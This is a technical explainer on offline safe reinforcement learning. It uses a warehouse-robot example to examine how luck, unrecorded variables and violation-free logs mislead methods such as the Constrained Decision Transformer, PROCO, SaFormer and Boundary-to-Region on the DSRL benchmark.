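The standard plot of a log for offline safe learning has one point per trajectory, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical. Suppose three operators each run the warehouse robot for a week of 100 trips, with a weekly limit of 10 near misses. The first always takes the short aisle and gets a reward of 1,000 with 30 near misses. The second always takes the long aisle and gets 600 with no near misses. The third takes the short aisle on 33 trips and the long aisle on the rest, and gets 732 with 10 near misses. The points rise from left to right because extra reward comes with extra near misses.

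The point at 1,000 raises the estimated reward of the short aisle, and only the cost estimate keeps the learner from choosing it. If that estimate is slightly too low, the learner moves towards the first operator's behaviour and exceeds the limit.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the temptation by comparing the best reward on each side of the limit:

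$$\varepsilon=\max_{\tau:\,C(\tau)\le\kappa}R(\tau)\;-\;\max_{\tau:\,C(\tau)\ge\kappa}R(\tau).$$

Here ε is 732 − 1,000 = −268. When ε is positive, the most rewarding trajectories are also within the limit, and a learner that ignores cost may end up safe anyway. The researchers conjecture that a smaller ε makes a problem harder. In their tests, standard offline methods with no cost constraint did well on logs with a large ε and worse as ε shrank. Values of ε can only be compared between logs of the same task.

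The measure also assumes that some policy can reproduce any trajectory in the log, which is false when outcomes depend on luck. With one point per trip, a plot of the original warehouse log has 56 points at reward 10 and cost 0, 24 at reward 10 and cost 1, and 20 at reward 6 and cost 0. No policy can choose to have only the lucky trips, even though the plot makes it look as if the robot could earn 10 without any near misses. Deleting the 24 trips with near misses and copying the rest would send the robot through the short aisle 74% of the time, at a true cost of 0.22, over twice the limit.

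Averaging over trips by the same operator reduces the effect of luck. With shifts of ten trips and a limit of one near miss per shift, an operator who always takes the short aisle would meet the limit in 15% of shifts. Over weeks of 100 trips, that operator would practically never meet the limit.

### DSRL, the standard set of logs

Most methods in this field are tested on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which contains over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks in three environments (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

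| Environment | Tasks | Trajectories | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | reach a goal without touching hazards, or run below a speed limit |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 14,498 | run or circle inside a boundary, in shorter episodes |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | drive in traffic without crashing, speeding or leaving the road |

The researchers produced the logs by training policies online with several safe-learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, which gave behaviour ranging from overly cautious to reckless. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a standard driver model. They then pooled the trajectories and applied a density filter, which removes some trajectories where the cost-reward plot is crowded.

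The filter makes the logs more varied, but it also makes the share of violations depend on a design choice. When an action's outcome depends partly on chance, the filter could even distort the estimated risk of that action. If a similar filter cut each of the three clusters of warehouse trips to 20 trips, half of the remaining short trips would contain a near miss, and the learner would estimate a near-miss rate of 0.5 for short trips instead of 0.3.

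DSRL reports two scores. For a policy with average total reward R_π and average total cost C_π, they are

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon},$$

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest total rewards observed for the task. The small constant ϵ prevents division by zero when κ is zero, and is itself zero otherwise. A normalised cost of 1 or less counts as safe. The best warehouse policy scores 0.33 for reward and 1 for cost, and "always short" scores 1 and 3.

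The published scores average over three cost limits, which can hide a violation. With limits of 20, 40 and 80, a policy that always incurs a cost of 30 has an average normalised cost of 0.875, so it counts as safe although it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

DSRL also can't be used to check whether a cost is the right one, because a formula in the simulator produces every cost label. Gong and colleagues point out that experts often design the rewards and costs in such datasets. If the warehouse were a DSRL task with the contact-only cost and a limit of 0.1, "always short" would score 1 for reward and 0.2 for cost, a nearly perfect result despite the frequent near misses.

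### Thin, one-sided and mislabelled logs

DSRL includes filters that deliberately damage a log so researchers can see which methods perform worse. When Liu and colleagues reduced the number of trajectories, most methods produced policies with higher costs. CPQ (the method of Xu and colleagues) and BCQ-Lag, two forms of Q-learning with a cost estimate, were especially sensitive. The Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that imitates logged behaviour, still performed well.

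Where a log's trajectories fall on the plot of reward against cost matters, as well as how many there are. Removing the more rewarding trajectories from the low-cost half left a "tempting" log, in which high reward mostly came with high cost. In BulletSafetyGym, training on this log usually produced policies with high reward and high cost. Removing the rewarding trajectories from the high-cost half tended to make the policies safer.

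Another filter tests the effect of mislabelling by giving 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories a high reward and a cost below the limit. Several methods performed much worse on this data, and CPQ earned less reward and incurred more cost on SafetyGymnasium.

Mislabelling has a milder effect in the warehouse. If one in ten near misses were logged as clean trips, the estimated rate for the short aisle would be 0.27, the learner would choose p = 0.37, and the true cost would exceed the limit by 11%. Longer tasks may suffer more because each Bellman backup passes the error from a false label to the values of earlier steps.

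A suspiciously good point on the plot may be mislabelled or lucky, so someone has to check the video or the incident report. A false label should be corrected, but a lucky trip is evidence and should stay in the data. Deleting all 56 clean short trips would make the short aisle look certain to cause a near miss.

### Variables that nobody recorded

The people who produced a log often knew things that are not in it. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines an *unobserved confounder* as a missing variable that influenced both the action and the reward. A missing variable can also influence both the action and the cost.

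Suppose a dispatcher could see whether workers were in the short aisle, but the log didn't record this. The aisle was clear on 60 of the 100 trips and busy on the other 40. The dispatcher sent the robot through it on all 60 of the clear trips and 20 of the busy ones. If a near miss happens on 10% of short trips when the aisle is clear and 90% when it is busy, the log contains 6 + 18 = 24 near misses in 80 short trips, as before.

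A robot that can't see the workers will enter the aisle whether or not it is busy. Its true rate of near misses there is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, not the 0.3 estimated from the logs. A policy that takes the short aisle one trip in three therefore has a cost of 0.14, which is 40% over the limit. Logging more trips under the same dispatcher would not correct this estimate.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) demonstrates the problem in the video game Pong. A skilled player hits the ball to the centre mainly when the opponent is stuck in a corner. The learner trained on this play could not see the opponent, so shots to the centre looked better than they were. Standard deep Q-learning failed to find an effective policy.

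Their remedy is to assume the worst about the cases in which the logged player chose something else. For the warehouse, this means assuming that all 20 long trips would have ended in a near miss had they gone through the short aisle. The highest possible rate is then

$$0.8\times0.3+0.2\times1=0.44,$$

which is just above the true 0.42. Planning with 0.44 gives p = 0.23 and keeps the robot within its limit. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim apply the same reasoning to rewards at every step of the Bellman backup, and their method consistently beat the standard one on twelve Atari games with hidden information. The bound becomes very loose for rare actions, however. If the log showed the short aisle on only 5% of trips, the worst-case assumption would supply the other 95% of the estimate.

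A narrower range requires an assumption about how strongly the hidden variable affected decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) shows that even a small influence on every decision can badly bias the estimated value of a policy. Many estimators multiply together one ratio of action probabilities per step, so if each ratio is 10% too low, the product over 20 steps is too low by a factor of about eight.

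The range of estimates for a policy's value is narrower if the hidden information affected only one decision. In sepsis, for example, an undiagnosed heart condition may delay the first antibiotics, after which the care team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations of such cases, Namkoong and colleagues obtained ranges narrow enough to choose between policies. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation when the range is wide, unless more data can resolve the confounding.

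According to *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025), offline data cannot rule out an unmeasured confounder, a variable that affected both the decisions and the outcomes but was not logged. The practical check is therefore to ask the dispatchers, drivers or doctors what they looked at before deciding. If a variable they used is missing from the log, a recorded stand-in for it can help. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that slightly noisy stand-ins were enough in its small simulated problems.

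Recording the variable is better still. If the warehouse robot could see whether the aisle was busy, the robot could use the aisle on every clear trip and a few busy ones, for a reward of 8.58 at a cost of 0.1. But the robot must also have this information when it acts. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) studies variables that are logged but unavailable to the deployed policy. In that case, researchers can still use the log to test how much the missing information matters.

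### A log with no violations

A cost critic can't learn which actions are unsafe from a log that contains no violations. Every recorded cost is zero, so the Bellman backup becomes Q_c(s, a) = γ 𝔼[Q_c(s′, a′)], and a critic that outputs zero everywhere satisfies it exactly. The estimated cost then never exceeds the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier λ falls to zero and training optimizes reward alone.

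Such logs are common because people intervene. If an operator presses the stop button when a robot is about to hit a shelf, the log ends in a state that looks safe, even though the robot's momentum would otherwise have carried it into the shelf. Imitating the log doesn't solve this. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) notes that a policy fitted only to safe data isn't strictly guaranteed to be safe, because the fit can give some probability to behaviour outside the data.

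*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROCO, a method that generates artificial violations to make up for those missing from the log. PROCO first trains several neural networks on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action, then keeps the five most accurate.

A language model then turns a verbal description of the danger into a cost function written as code. The prompt explains what each number in the state means and asks for a function that also flags states close to a violation. PROCO tests the function on up to 100 known unsafe examples, all of which it should flag, and on the safe log, where it should flag between 10% and 30% of the states. If the function fails, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.

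In one task, the rule was to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and not to touch pillars. The first function flagged only 2% of the safe states and the second flagged 40%. The third passed. It treated anything within 0.45 metres of a hazard or 0.6 metres of a pillar as unsafe. In a walking task with a speed limit, the first function had a 5% margin but still missed two of the 100 unsafe examples, because the log recorded speed at the end of each step and the robot could exceed the limit in between. Raising the margin to 15% fixed this.

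With both parts ready, PROCO starts from logged states, simulates what the current policy would do next with some random variation, and keeps the simulated paths that end in a flagged state. It uses them to learn which states lead unavoidably to a violation. Let h(s) be positive in a flagged state and zero or negative elsewhere, and let T̂(s, a) be the set of next states that the networks predict. The learned value satisfies

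$$Q_h(s,a)=(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\Bigl\{h(s),\ W(s,a)\Bigr\},\qquad W(s,a)=\max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\ \min_{u}\,Q_h(s',u).$$

Here W(s, a) is the worst value among the predicted next states, and u is the robot's next action. Taking the minimum over u means assuming that the robot takes the safest action next, and taking the maximum over s′ means assuming that the worst predicted next state occurs. The reward estimates and the final policy still come from the real log, so simulated rewards cannot distort them.

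The wide safety margin compensates for prediction errors, which grow with each simulated step. It enlarges the danger zone, so a simulation reaches the zone in fewer steps. Xue and colleagues needed to simulate only one step. When they simulated five, the average normalised cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41, mostly because of navigation tasks that were hard to predict.

The PROCO experiments used 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks, with every violation removed from the logs except the 100 examples per task used to check the cost function. The experiments added PROCO to three existing methods: FISOR (by Zheng and colleagues), CAPS and LSPC.

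| Method | Reward alone | Cost alone | Safe tasks alone | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |

Plain imitation of the violation-free logs was safe on none of the tasks, with an average cost of 4.44. PROCO is much safer, but the standard for "safe" is lenient. The stated aim was zero violations, yet the scores divide total cost by 10, so a policy with ten unsafe steps per episode counts as safe. The added safety also comes with a large loss of reward. In several tasks, the reward score with FISOR is close to zero, which suggests that the robot avoids violations partly by achieving very little.

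Most of the improvement seems to come from the written cost function. When Xue and colleagues used it to relabel the log, FISOR's average cost fell to 1.27 even without the simulated violations. Removing the instruction to be cautious from the full method gave a cost of 1.51, and removing the checks gave 1.45. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert could write the function instead.

PROCO therefore has the same problems as hand-written costs. It works only if the log records the quantities in the rule, and the checks cannot find a harm that the description omits. The target of flagging 10% to 30% of safe states is also a tuning choice, with no particular connection to how dangerous those states are. PROCO is most useful when violations are scarce. When all of the original violations were restored, adding PROCO to FISOR improved safety but reduced reward somewhat.

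### From the log to a training method

The family of methods to try first depends on what the log contains and on the kind of limit. The table gives only starting points, because results vary widely from task to task.

Two kinds of log need more specialised methods. *SafeMIL* (2025) handles logs with no reward or cost labels, if someone has marked a few trajectories as undesirable. It learns a cost function from them and then imitates the better part of the unlabelled data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses small logs where the unsafe states are known. Its method blocks actions that it can't show to be safe with high probability, and improves on an existing policy using the remaining actions. The benefit was largest when data were scarce.

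| What the log contains | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Many good trajectories within the limit, with little luck involved | Imitation or a sequence model |
| Useful behaviour scattered across trajectories, with plenty of data and reliable cost labels | Q-learning with a cost estimate |
| Broad coverage from an unknown mix of policies, with a limit on the average | Distribution correction |
| Recorded violations, with a limit that must hold at every step | Feasible-region methods |
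| Few or no violations, but a danger that people can describe | Feasible-region methods with generated violations |
| No reward or cost labels, but some trajectories marked as undesirable | Imitation with a learned cost, as in SafeMIL |
| Little data, known unsafe states and a safe existing policy | Shielded policy improvement, as in Galesloot and colleagues |

None of these choices corrects for a dispatcher who could see the aisle when the robot could not. If the interviews reveal that dispatchers relied on information the robot lacked, the project should start recording it, or at least work out how wrong the estimates could be, before anyone trains a policy.

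## Training by imitation and sequence models

The simplest way to train a policy from a log is to copy the behaviour in it. *Behaviour cloning* treats this as a prediction problem, in which the policy has to predict the logged action from the state. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\bigl[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr],$$

where D is the log. This raises the probability of each action in the states where the log shows it. The method needs no critic and no Lagrange multiplier, and the policy seldom picks an action that the log doesn't contain. But a copy is no safer than the original, which in the warehouse breaks the limit.

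An obvious improvement is to copy only the trajectories whose total cost is within the limit. Researchers usually call this version BC-Safe and the first one BC-All.

### Mistaking luck for safety

In the warehouse, BC-Safe copies only the 76 trips without a near miss, which, as noted earlier, still gives a cost of 0.22. Bayes' rule explains why the filter does so little:

$$P(a\mid \text{no near miss})\ \propto\ \pi_\beta(a)\,P(\text{no near miss}\mid a).$$

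The first factor on the right is how often the action appears in the log, and the second is the chance that it turns out well. The product is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the short aisle and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the long one. The short aisle's share is therefore 0.56/0.76, or 74%.

The error is treating the 56 clean short trips as examples of safe behaviour, when each was a risky choice that happened to turn out well. More data would not help, since a million trips would give the same 74%. A stricter limit would not help either, because any limit below 1 near miss per trip keeps the same 76 trips.

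BC-Safe nevertheless does well on many benchmarks, where results depend much less on luck. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out that most offline benchmark tasks are deterministic or nearly so, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again. They expect trouble in tasks such as driving or conversation, where the same action can lead to different results.

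### The Constrained Decision Transformer

BC-Safe also discards every trajectory over the limit, including any useful behaviour in it, and a new limit requires a new policy. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) trains on the whole log and takes the limit as an input.

CDT is a *sequence model*, which predicts the next item from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. It builds on the Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021), which learns to predict each action from recent states and actions and from the reward that the episode went on to collect. After training, a user asks for a high total reward, and the model produces the actions that usually came before such a total.

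Liu and colleagues added cost to the sequence. Each step of a trajectory now has four items: the state, the action, and two running totals,

$$R_t=\sum_{k\ge t} r_k,\qquad C_t=\sum_{k\ge t} c_k ,$$

which are the reward and cost still to come from step t onwards. For example, suppose a shift consists of a clean short trip, a short trip with a near miss, and a long trip. The pairs (R, C) for the three trips are (26, 1), (16, 1) and (6, 0). From the last pair, the model learns that with 6 units of reward and no cost still to come, the robot took the long aisle.

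Training is behaviour cloning with these extra inputs. Write o for the model's input, which covers the last ten steps. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\pi(a\mid o)-\omega\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid o))\bigr].$$

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the action probabilities are, and ω sets how strongly training rewards that spread. Liu and colleagues chose a policy with some randomness because a deterministic policy that misclassifies an unfamiliar action as safe will take it every time, while a random one will sometimes choose a different action.

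At deployment, the user enters a desired total reward and an allowed total cost. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost the robot just received. If the robot is allowed one near miss per shift and has it on the first trip, the model from then on imitates stretches of the log that had no further cost.

The user can easily ask for the impossible. Recall the three operators whose weekly rewards and near misses were 1,000 and 30, 600 and 0, and 732 and 10. Nobody in the log earned 1,000 with 10 near misses, so a model asked for that combination might favour either the reward or the cost. CDT resolves the conflict by adding relabelled trajectories to the log before training:

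1. Pick a cost κ′ at random from the range in the log, and a reward ρ higher than any trajectory achieved at that cost.
2. Find the trajectory τ* with the highest reward among those with a cost of at most κ′.
3. Add a copy of τ* with the same states and actions, but with ρ − R(τ*) added to every reward total and κ′ − C(τ*) added to every cost total.

For a requested reward of 1,000 and cost of 10, step 2 finds the third operator's week, and step 3 adds 268 to its reward totals. The model then learns to respond to this request with the best behaviour that stays within the cost limit.

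Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five BulletSafetyGym tasks in which simulated cars, drones and a four-legged robot run or circle inside boundaries. The cost limit was 10 per episode. In the table, reward is on a scale from 0 to 100 and a cost of 1 equals the limit.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 78.8 | 1.03 | 3 of 5 |
| BC-Safe | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
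| Cloning only trajectories with costs near the limit | 79.5 | 1.14 | 3 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost input | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT with a deterministic policy | 86.0 | 4.55 | 1 of 5 |

A cost input alone was clearly not enough. Relabelling and randomness both mattered, although the deterministic version's average mostly reflects a single task with a cost of 17.5. The entropy term made little difference. CDT's advantage over BC-Safe varied by task, from 2 points of reward for a running car to 31 for a running drone.

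To test other limits, Liu and colleagues changed the requested cost without retraining. The actual cost rose and fell with the request and stayed below it. When they requested a higher cost than any logged trajectory had, the actual cost levelled off. A warehouse could therefore tighten its limit for a busy season by changing one number. The same design should extend to separate limits for contacts and near misses, and *CORMA* (2026) develops a sequence model for several constraints.

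However, CDT must observe rewards and costs while it operates. A robot that can't detect near misses never reduces its allowance, so it behaves as if it had caused none. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that CDT has no rigorous safety guarantee and that badly chosen requests can worsen its performance.

### Asking for a lucky outcome

CDT makes the luck problem worse in the warehouse. Suppose the user asks for a reward of 10 and a cost of 0 on a single trip. The log contains 56 such trips, all through the short aisle, so the model sends the robot that way every time. The true average cost is 0.3 per trip, three times the limit and higher than the cost of copying the whole log. Relabelling doesn't help because the log contains this combination, so it doesn't count as impossible. Asking for a reward of 6 and a cost of 0 would be safe, but the robot would take the long aisle every time. No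 single-trip outcome in the log corresponds to the best policy, which takes the short aisle on one trip in three.

Paster and colleagues demonstrate the same failure with a small gambling game. One action always pays 1, while another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A model asked for a reward of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. They prove that such a model, given unlimited data, reliably achieves an outcome only if

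$$P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\ \text{outcome}).$$

Knowing the final outcome must not change the odds of any random event along the way. A cost of 0 in the short aisle fails this test, because the chance of a near miss is 30% before the trip but zero once we know the cost was 0.

One method labels each trajectory with the average reward of a group of trajectories that show similar behaviour, instead of with its own reward. A neural network sorts the trajectories into groups, and training pushes it towards groups that help predict the policy's actions but not how random events turn out. This raised the score on the puzzle game 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81, where 1 is the best possible, and the score in Connect Four against a partly random opponent from 0.80 to 0.99.

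Paster and colleagues averaged only rewards, but the same step should work for costs. In the warehouse, the two groups would be short trips, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.3, and long trips, with a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. Neither group would have the misleading combination of a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.

Liu and colleagues recognised that lucky trajectories could mislead CDT, but treated them as rare outliers. The risk is greatest in relabelling, because the safe trajectory with the best score is also the most likely to have been lucky. One of their remedies sometimes uses a neighbouring trajectory instead of the best one, and another deletes trajectories in sparse areas of the cost-reward plot. They tested both by disguising up to 2% of the high-cost drone trajectories as safe ones. The first remedy kept the policy within the limit at every level tested, while the second failed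 at 2%. In the warehouse, though, more than half of trips are lucky, so there are no outliers to remove.

### SaFormer's check on proposed actions

*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a second network to check the sequence model's proposed actions against a cost limit, the only input the user enters. From that limit and the remaining allowance, SaFormer generates a range of plausible future rewards and proposes an action for each. The second network, ζ, predicts the total future cost of each proposal. SaFormer discards every proposal whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining allowance, then executes the one with the highest associated reward. If none passes, it generates more proposals.

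The second network learns from the actual costs in the log by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C_t-\zeta(\text{recent states and actions}))^2\bigr].$$

The average is the prediction that minimizes squared error, so the check corrects for luck. In the warehouse, ζ would predict 0.3 for the short aisle because it learns from both near misses and clean trips. With a limit of 0.1, the check would reject the short aisle. But it evaluates one action at a time and cannot allow an occasional short trip, so the robot would always take the long aisle and earn 6 instead of 7.33.

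The check can also fail in longer episodes, because the predicted cost assumes that the robot will keep behaving like the people in the log. Suppose an episode is a week of 100 trips with a limit of 10 near misses, and every operator averages 0.24 near misses per trip, as in the original log. Even if the first trip uses the long aisle, the predicted cost of the other 99 is about 24. The check would therefore reject both aisles on the first trip, although a robot that always takes the long aisle would cause no near misses.

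Zhang and colleagues tested SaFormer on simulated walking and running robots, with motor torque as the cost. They added costs to existing logs that had been collected without safety in mind, and set limits at the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of the logged costs. On the HalfCheetah robot, SaFormer met 11 of 12 limits across three logs without retraining. Without the check, the policy broke the limit in 55.6% of cases across their experiments. However, the check could also lower the reward, which fell from about 11,400 to 9,100 at one HalfCheetah limit.

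Some of these limits were also easy to meet. On one log they ranged from 4,490 to 4,526, and an ordinary Decision Transformer with no cost input had a cost of 4,532, less than 1% above the strictest limit. SaFormer's one failure was on the smallest log, with 202 trajectories, where its cost was 4,203 and the limit was 3,928. Zhang and colleagues met this limit and tighter ones only by letting the robot collect 200 new trajectories, which a strictly offline project can't do.

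### Treating the limit as a boundary

CDT also treats the cost limit as a target. It learns which actions preceded a particular cost, so when a user asks for a cost of 10, it imitates trajectories that cost about 10, even though the user wants a cost of *at most* 10. Su and colleagues argue that few trajectories have costs close to the limit, so the model has little data to learn from where a small error would cause a violation.

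Their method, Boundary-to-Region, first deletes every trajectory over the limit. It then shifts the cost totals of each remaining trajectory by a constant:

$$C'_t=C_t+\bigl(\kappa-C(\tau)\bigr).$$

Every trajectory now starts with the full allowance κ, whatever its total cost. With the three operators and a limit of 10, the method deletes the first week and leaves the third unchanged. It adds 10 to the second week's cost totals, so that week starts with an allowance of 10 and ends with all of it left. An allowance of 10 now means a total cost of 10 or less. The method resembles BC-Safe, except that the user can still ask for a high reward and the model keeps track of the remaining allowance.

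Boundary-to-Region met the limits on average in 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks. It failed on three circling tasks, two for a car and one for a four-legged robot, where the high-reward trajectories in the log also had high costs. Removing the shift raised the cost in nearly all of the nine tasks tested and left the reward the same.

A simpler approach is to give CDT a cost target below the real limit, but how well this works depends heavily on the task. Su and colleagues tested it on four tasks, with targets from 70% to 100% of the limit. In two tasks, CDT did about as well as their method, Boundary-to-Region. In a driving task with medium traffic, CDT's cost was still 1.85 times the limit at the 70% setting, compared with 0.63 times for Boundary-to-Region. In a harder driving task, CDT stayed within the limit but earned about half as much reward.

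Deleting the unsafe trajectories can leave very little data. As the data shrinks, Su and colleagues' results are more erratic than the graceful decline they describe. With 5% of the safe trajectories, the cost was about 2.4 times the limit in two of four tasks. In the driving task with medium traffic, the cost was 0.33 with 5% of the data, 2.57 with 20% and 0.09 with 50%.

A model trained for a single limit also loses much of CDT's flexibility. In an exploratory test, Su and colleagues recovered some of it by preparing separate copies of the log for limits of 10, 20 and 40 and training one model on all of them. This model performed about as well as models trained for each limit separately.

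Boundary-to-Region does not correct for luck. In the warehouse, it keeps the 76 clean trips, and requesting a reward of 10 again selects only the short ones, giving a true cost of 0.3. Su and colleagues give a theorem that the total cost stays within the limit with high probability, but it assumes that the model can predict each step's cost with a small average error. No prediction for a short warehouse trip has an average error below 0.3. The proof also has a gap, because its final step shows only that the total cost stays below κ plus half of a safety margin, while the theorem states that it stays below κ.

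### Learning from bad examples as well as good ones

BC-Safe and Boundary-to-Region discard unsafe trajectories, although these contain evidence about what to avoid. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, use both safe and unsafe trajectories. They label the safe trajectories with the highest rewards as desirable, and the safe trajectories with the lowest rewards and all unsafe trajectories as undesirable.

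Training starts with ordinary behaviour cloning on the whole log, which gives a reference policy π_ref. The new policy then gets a score for each trajectory,

$$\psi(\tau)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where α is a positive constant. The score is positive if the new policy makes the trajectory's actions more likely than the reference policy does, and negative if it makes them less likely. The loss is

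$$-\sum_{\text{desirable}} w_\tau\log\sigma(\psi(\tau))\;-\sum_{\text{undesirable}} w_\tau\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\psi(\tau))\bigr).$$

The function σ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1, and w_τ is the trajectory's weight. Minimising the loss gives desirable trajectories high scores and undesirable ones low scores. Cloning the good trajectories and subtracting the same loss for the bad ones would be more direct but unstable, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit as the probability approaches zero. With the loss above, the benefit of lowering a bad trajectory's score levels off.

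In DSRL tests with three cost limits per task, the method's average cost was within the limits on every BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive task, but not on every SafetyGymnasium task. The reference policy was essential, since without the initial cloning, the average BulletSafetyGym reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Gong and colleagues also tried training on only one kind of trajectory. The policy learned little about what to do from undesirable trajectories alone, and using both kinds worked best. The results may depend on the setup, because Su and colleagues report an average MetaDrive reward of 0.35 for this method, compared with 0.53 in the original paper.

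Bad examples do help correct for luck, because the 24 near misses now count against the short aisle. Suppose the warehouse labels its 76 clean trips as desirable and the other 24 as undesirable, sets α to 1, and follows the paper in giving more weight to desirable trips with higher rewards. If the two groups have equal total weight before that adjustment, the loss is lowest when the robot takes the short aisle on 53% of trips, for a cost of 0.16. If the desirable group instead has half the weight of the undesirable group, the share falls to 29% and the cost to 0.09.

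Gong and colleagues tested both weightings and found that the choice made little difference to cost in their three tasks, but in the warehouse it determines whether the policy is safe. The limit has no influence, because limits of 0.1 and 0.5 split the trips in the same way. Someone would have to find the right weighting another way, such as by estimating the average cost of the policy each one produces.

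### Adding estimates of future reward and cost

Imitating whole trajectories also makes it hard to combine the good parts of different ones, a process researchers call *stitching*. Suppose one operator is careful in the morning and reckless in the afternoon, while another does the opposite, and both exceed the weekly limit. BC-Safe discards both records, although together they contain a full day of careful driving.

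Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add it to a model like CDT by training critics for reward and cost alongside the policy. The policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert a-\pi\rVert^2-\alpha_1 Q_r(s,\pi)+\alpha_2 Q_c(s,\pi)\bigr],$$

where π stands for the action that the model produces and a for the logged one. The first term keeps the policy close to the log, the second favours actions with high estimated future reward, and the third penalises those with high estimated future cost. The two α's set the balance. At deployment, the program tries several combinations of requested reward and cost and gets a proposed action from each. It discards actions whose estimated cost exceeds the allowance and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. The user no longer has to guess which request will work.

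This method stayed within a cost limit of 10 on all 38 DSRL tasks, which none of the eight methods compared with it did. On a hopping task with a speed limit, relabelling alone gave a reward of 0.54 and a cost of 0.65. Adding both critics to training and using them to choose actions raised the reward to 0.88 and lowered the cost to 0.45.

The perfect safety record needs qualification. For each task, Hu and colleagues ran several configurations in the simulator and reported the one with the highest reward among those within the limit. A project with only logged data and no simulator cannot choose its settings this way. The reported policy's safety also matters little on three button-pressing tasks, where its normalised reward was negative, meaning it earned less than the lowest reward on record for the task.

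The theory behind the method also assumes that the environment is nearly deterministic. If each step deviates from its expected result with probability ε, the error bound contains a term of at least 4εH² for an episode of H steps. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this term is at least 400, although the total cost in the setting analysed cannot exceed 100.

In practice, the method can account for luck because its cost critic learns from near misses as well as clean trips. An accurate critic would give the short aisle a cost of 0.3, so the method would reject it under a limit of 0.1, as SaFormer's check does. But the critic can underestimate cost because Hu and colleagues train two networks for each critic and use the lower estimate, which is cautious for reward but optimistic for cost.

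## Training by Q-learning with a cost estimate

Hu and colleagues added critics to a model that mainly imitates, whereas Q-learning relies mainly on the critics. The critics estimate the future reward and cost of each action, and training shifts the policy towards actions with good estimates. Because the Bellman backup carries values from each step to the one before, Q-learning can combine careful decisions one operator made in the morning with those another made in the afternoon. But with less imitation to constrain the policy, a wrong estimate can lead it to any action.

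### Two conditions that can conflict

The obvious recipe takes a reward critic and a cost critic, adds a penalty for leaving the data, and sets the price of cost with a multiplier. Xu and colleagues write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[Q_r(s,a)]\qquad\text{while keeping}\qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_c(s,a)]\le\kappa\quad\text{and}\quad D(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\xi,$$

where states come from the log and actions from the new policy. Each condition has its own multiplier. BCQ-Lagrangian keeps the policy near the log by training a generative model of the logged actions and allowing only small changes to its output. BEAR-Lagrangian instead penalises a statistical distance between the policy's actions and the logged ones.

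With a mixed log, there may be no policy that meets both conditions. In the warehouse, the logged behaviour takes the short aisle on 80% of trips, while the limit allows at most one trip in three. Suppose D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. With ξ = 0.1, the robot must take the short aisle on at least 60% of trips, so its cost is at least 0.18. The best warehouse policy has a divergence of 0.51, so any smaller ξ rules it out.

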